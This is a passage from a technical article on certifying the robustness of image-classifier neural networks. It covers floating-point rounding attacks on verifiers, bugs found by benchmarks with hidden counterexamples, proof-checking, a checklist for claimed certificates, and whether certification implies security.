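| Order 1 | 15 blocks, each with a 1 between parts of ω and −ω | yes | none |
| Order 2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then ω − ω | yes | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order 3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | no | all |

DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed the second order test, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since no theorem guarantees that they would pass. The network with the first order detector, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had 0.11% accuracy when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. A certificate for this network would need to specify the batch size.

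They do not offer a verifier that is sound in practice, and they expect that one would require strong assumptions about the deployment environment. A deterministic environment would help greatly, but the verifier would have to account for every detail of it. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to bound.

### How large the errors usually are

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller. A float32 operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When a neuron adds 576 products, the worst-case error is roughly 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of their absolute values. In the original four-pixel network, the total error is below 10⁻⁵, far less than the 0.05 margin bound from back-substitution.

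Murray looked for false certificates from a Lipschitz-based certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates in exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof assumes that the network itself uses real arithmetic. Searches near the decision boundary did find false certificates on three ordinarily built networks, but only at tiny ℓ2 radii:

| Number format | Radii of the false certificates |
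|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates in float32. Murray then added 10⁶ to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much like the change to r₂ above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates became false. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network made at least 370 certificates false.

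Rounding is therefore a minor concern for someone who trained the network, runs it in float32 and has margin bounds well above zero. It matters more when the weights come from an untrusted source, the network runs in a 16-bit format or the bounds are very close to zero. Complete verifiers are more exposed to rounding errors than the certifier in these tests, because they compute an exact minimum, while the certifier's loose Lipschitz constant leaves some slack. A cautious user can record the margin bound and treat the result as undecided if the bound is smaller than the possible rounding error.

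### Bugs in the verifier

Programming errors can be much larger than rounding errors, and they can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. At the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and the organisers later traced this result to a fault involving an external solver. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 a new tool, ACT, also reported proofs for all 200 problems in this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool refuted ACT's results, but they could still be wrong.

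Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with known counterexamples. They chose a random point near the edge of each box and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the rest of the box look robust. They kept only counterexamples that strong attacks missed, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

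Any proof of robustness for one of these 206 cases must be wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both produced false proofs for two convolutional networks with average pooling. Both tools compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which had a bug that gave wrong bounds when pooling windows overlapped or left gaps. The developers have since fixed it. Marabou's 2023 version produced false proofs for two vision transformers and a network with hyperbolic tangent activations. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version produced none, though neither supported the transformers. No tool produced a false proof for the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling.

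The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one, although the organisers also count missing counterexamples as wrong results. Vibecheck, which came second overall, received no penalties. Its developers built it in two months, using an AI coding tool to write the program.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples after a small tolerance reversed the verdict on 19 of NNV's proofs in 2025. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance in a fixed version of the reference software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so results very close to the boundary can still depend on numerical details.

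### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier outputs evidence that a smaller, separate program can check. For branch and bound, the evidence can be the splits and, for each final case, the multipliers that combine the constraints into a positive lower bound. In the four-pixel example, the evidence is the split of z₃ at zero and the linear formula for the margin in each half. A checker can confirm in exact fractions that both formulas are at least 0.15 and that the two halves cover the box. This check doesn't depend on the correctness of the attack, the splitting rule or the gradient search that led to the proof.

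Several verifiers can produce proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method for producing them works only with a particular base verifier. The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal.

Another approach is to prove the verifier correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier. Their certifier is slow because it uses exact fractions. Calculating the constants for the CIFAR-10 network took it tens of hours, compared with 19.5 seconds for Murray's 64-bit method, which tracks its rounding errors. Murray verified the theory with Rocq, a proof checker, but the Python program used in the experiments has no such proof. Either proof can rule out errors in the reasoning it covers, but neither guarantees that the deployed network matches the one in the proof.

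### A checklist for a claimed certificate

Before relying on a certificate, a user can check the following:

- **The network.** The verified weights must be the deployed weights, after any conversion or compression. Running both versions on the same images can reveal differences, though it cannot prove that there are none.
- **Preprocessing.** A box around the network's input is not a box around the camera image if the system resizes, crops or compresses the image first.
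- **The number format.** A float32 certificate does not automatically apply to a 16-bit or 8-bit version.
- **Clipping.** If the verifier trimmed the box to valid pixel values, the deployed system must enforce the same limits. At ε = 0.2, the smallest margin in the four-pixel example is 0.05 when p₁ stops at 1, but −0.05 when p₁ can reach 1.1.
- **The units of ε.** Normalisation divides pixels by a standard deviation. If this is 0.25, a radius of 2/255 in the original image becomes 8/255 after normalisation. Applying 2/255 after normalisation certifies only half a grey level in the original image.
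- **The method.** Lipschitz constants estimated from samples and probabilistic bounds do not give sound certificates.
- **A counterexample search.** An attack should run on the deployed program, with its actual hardware and batch size. If it succeeds on a certified image, something is wrong. If it fails, a hidden counterexample may still exist.
- **A second verifier.** It should not share the first one's bounding code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because both used auto_LiRPA.
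- **Timeouts.** Certified accuracy must count unresolved images as not certified.

The way timeouts are counted can noticeably change certified accuracy. For their 2026 benchmark, Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on six networks with certified training, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. They report that 2,994 of 60,000 runs timed out, with a rate of up to 14.33% on a single network. If a verifier proves 3,000 of 10,000 images robust and times out on 1,433, certified accuracy is 30%, but leaving the timeouts out of the total would raise it to 35%.

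### What a valid certificate leaves uncovered

A valid certificate covers only the images in its box. Moving a white digit sideways by one pixel can change some pixels from black to white, an ℓ∞ distance of 1, although a person sees the same digit.

Certified accuracy is measured on the test images and does not certify new ones. If new images come from the same source, it is a good estimate of the share that a verifier could certify. For a certified accuracy of 65% on 10,000 images, the sampling error is about one percentage point. The share may be very different for images from another camera or location.

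The label can also be wrong. After deployment, inputs come without correct labels, so a verifier can prove only that the prediction stays the same.

### Does certified robustness imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate does not yet establish that a deployed network is secure. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It gives no information about whether someone has already altered the image, so an altered image can have a certificate too. In the four-pixel example, an attacker who is not limited to ε = 0.1 could change the image to (1, 1, 0, 0). The network would then choose the rival class, and a verifier could certify that choice at ε = 0.1.

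They also warn that certificates can guide attackers by showing them where no adversarial example exists, and recommend giving access only to trusted people. Users who hear the word "guarantee" may also neglect other protections.

The best reply is that distance is symmetric. If an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the system certifies the image it receives at radius ε, then the original image lies within that radius and the network gives it the same label. A system that acts only on certified images would therefore never act on a label changed by such an attacker. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker is known to have this limit, but point out that it may still be wrong.

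This reply answers much of their objection for attackers who stay within ε, but such a system would be hard to run because attackers could still make it reject images, and it would reject many unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's network labels 79.21% of the test images correctly but has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, so the system would reject about 18% of the correctly labeled images.

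The system would also need to verify every image as it arrives. Branch and bound can take minutes, which is too slow. Interval bounds are fast enough, but they certify almost no CIFAR-10 images for the MTL-IBP network. They certify far more for the network trained with plain IBP, but that network has lower clean accuracy.
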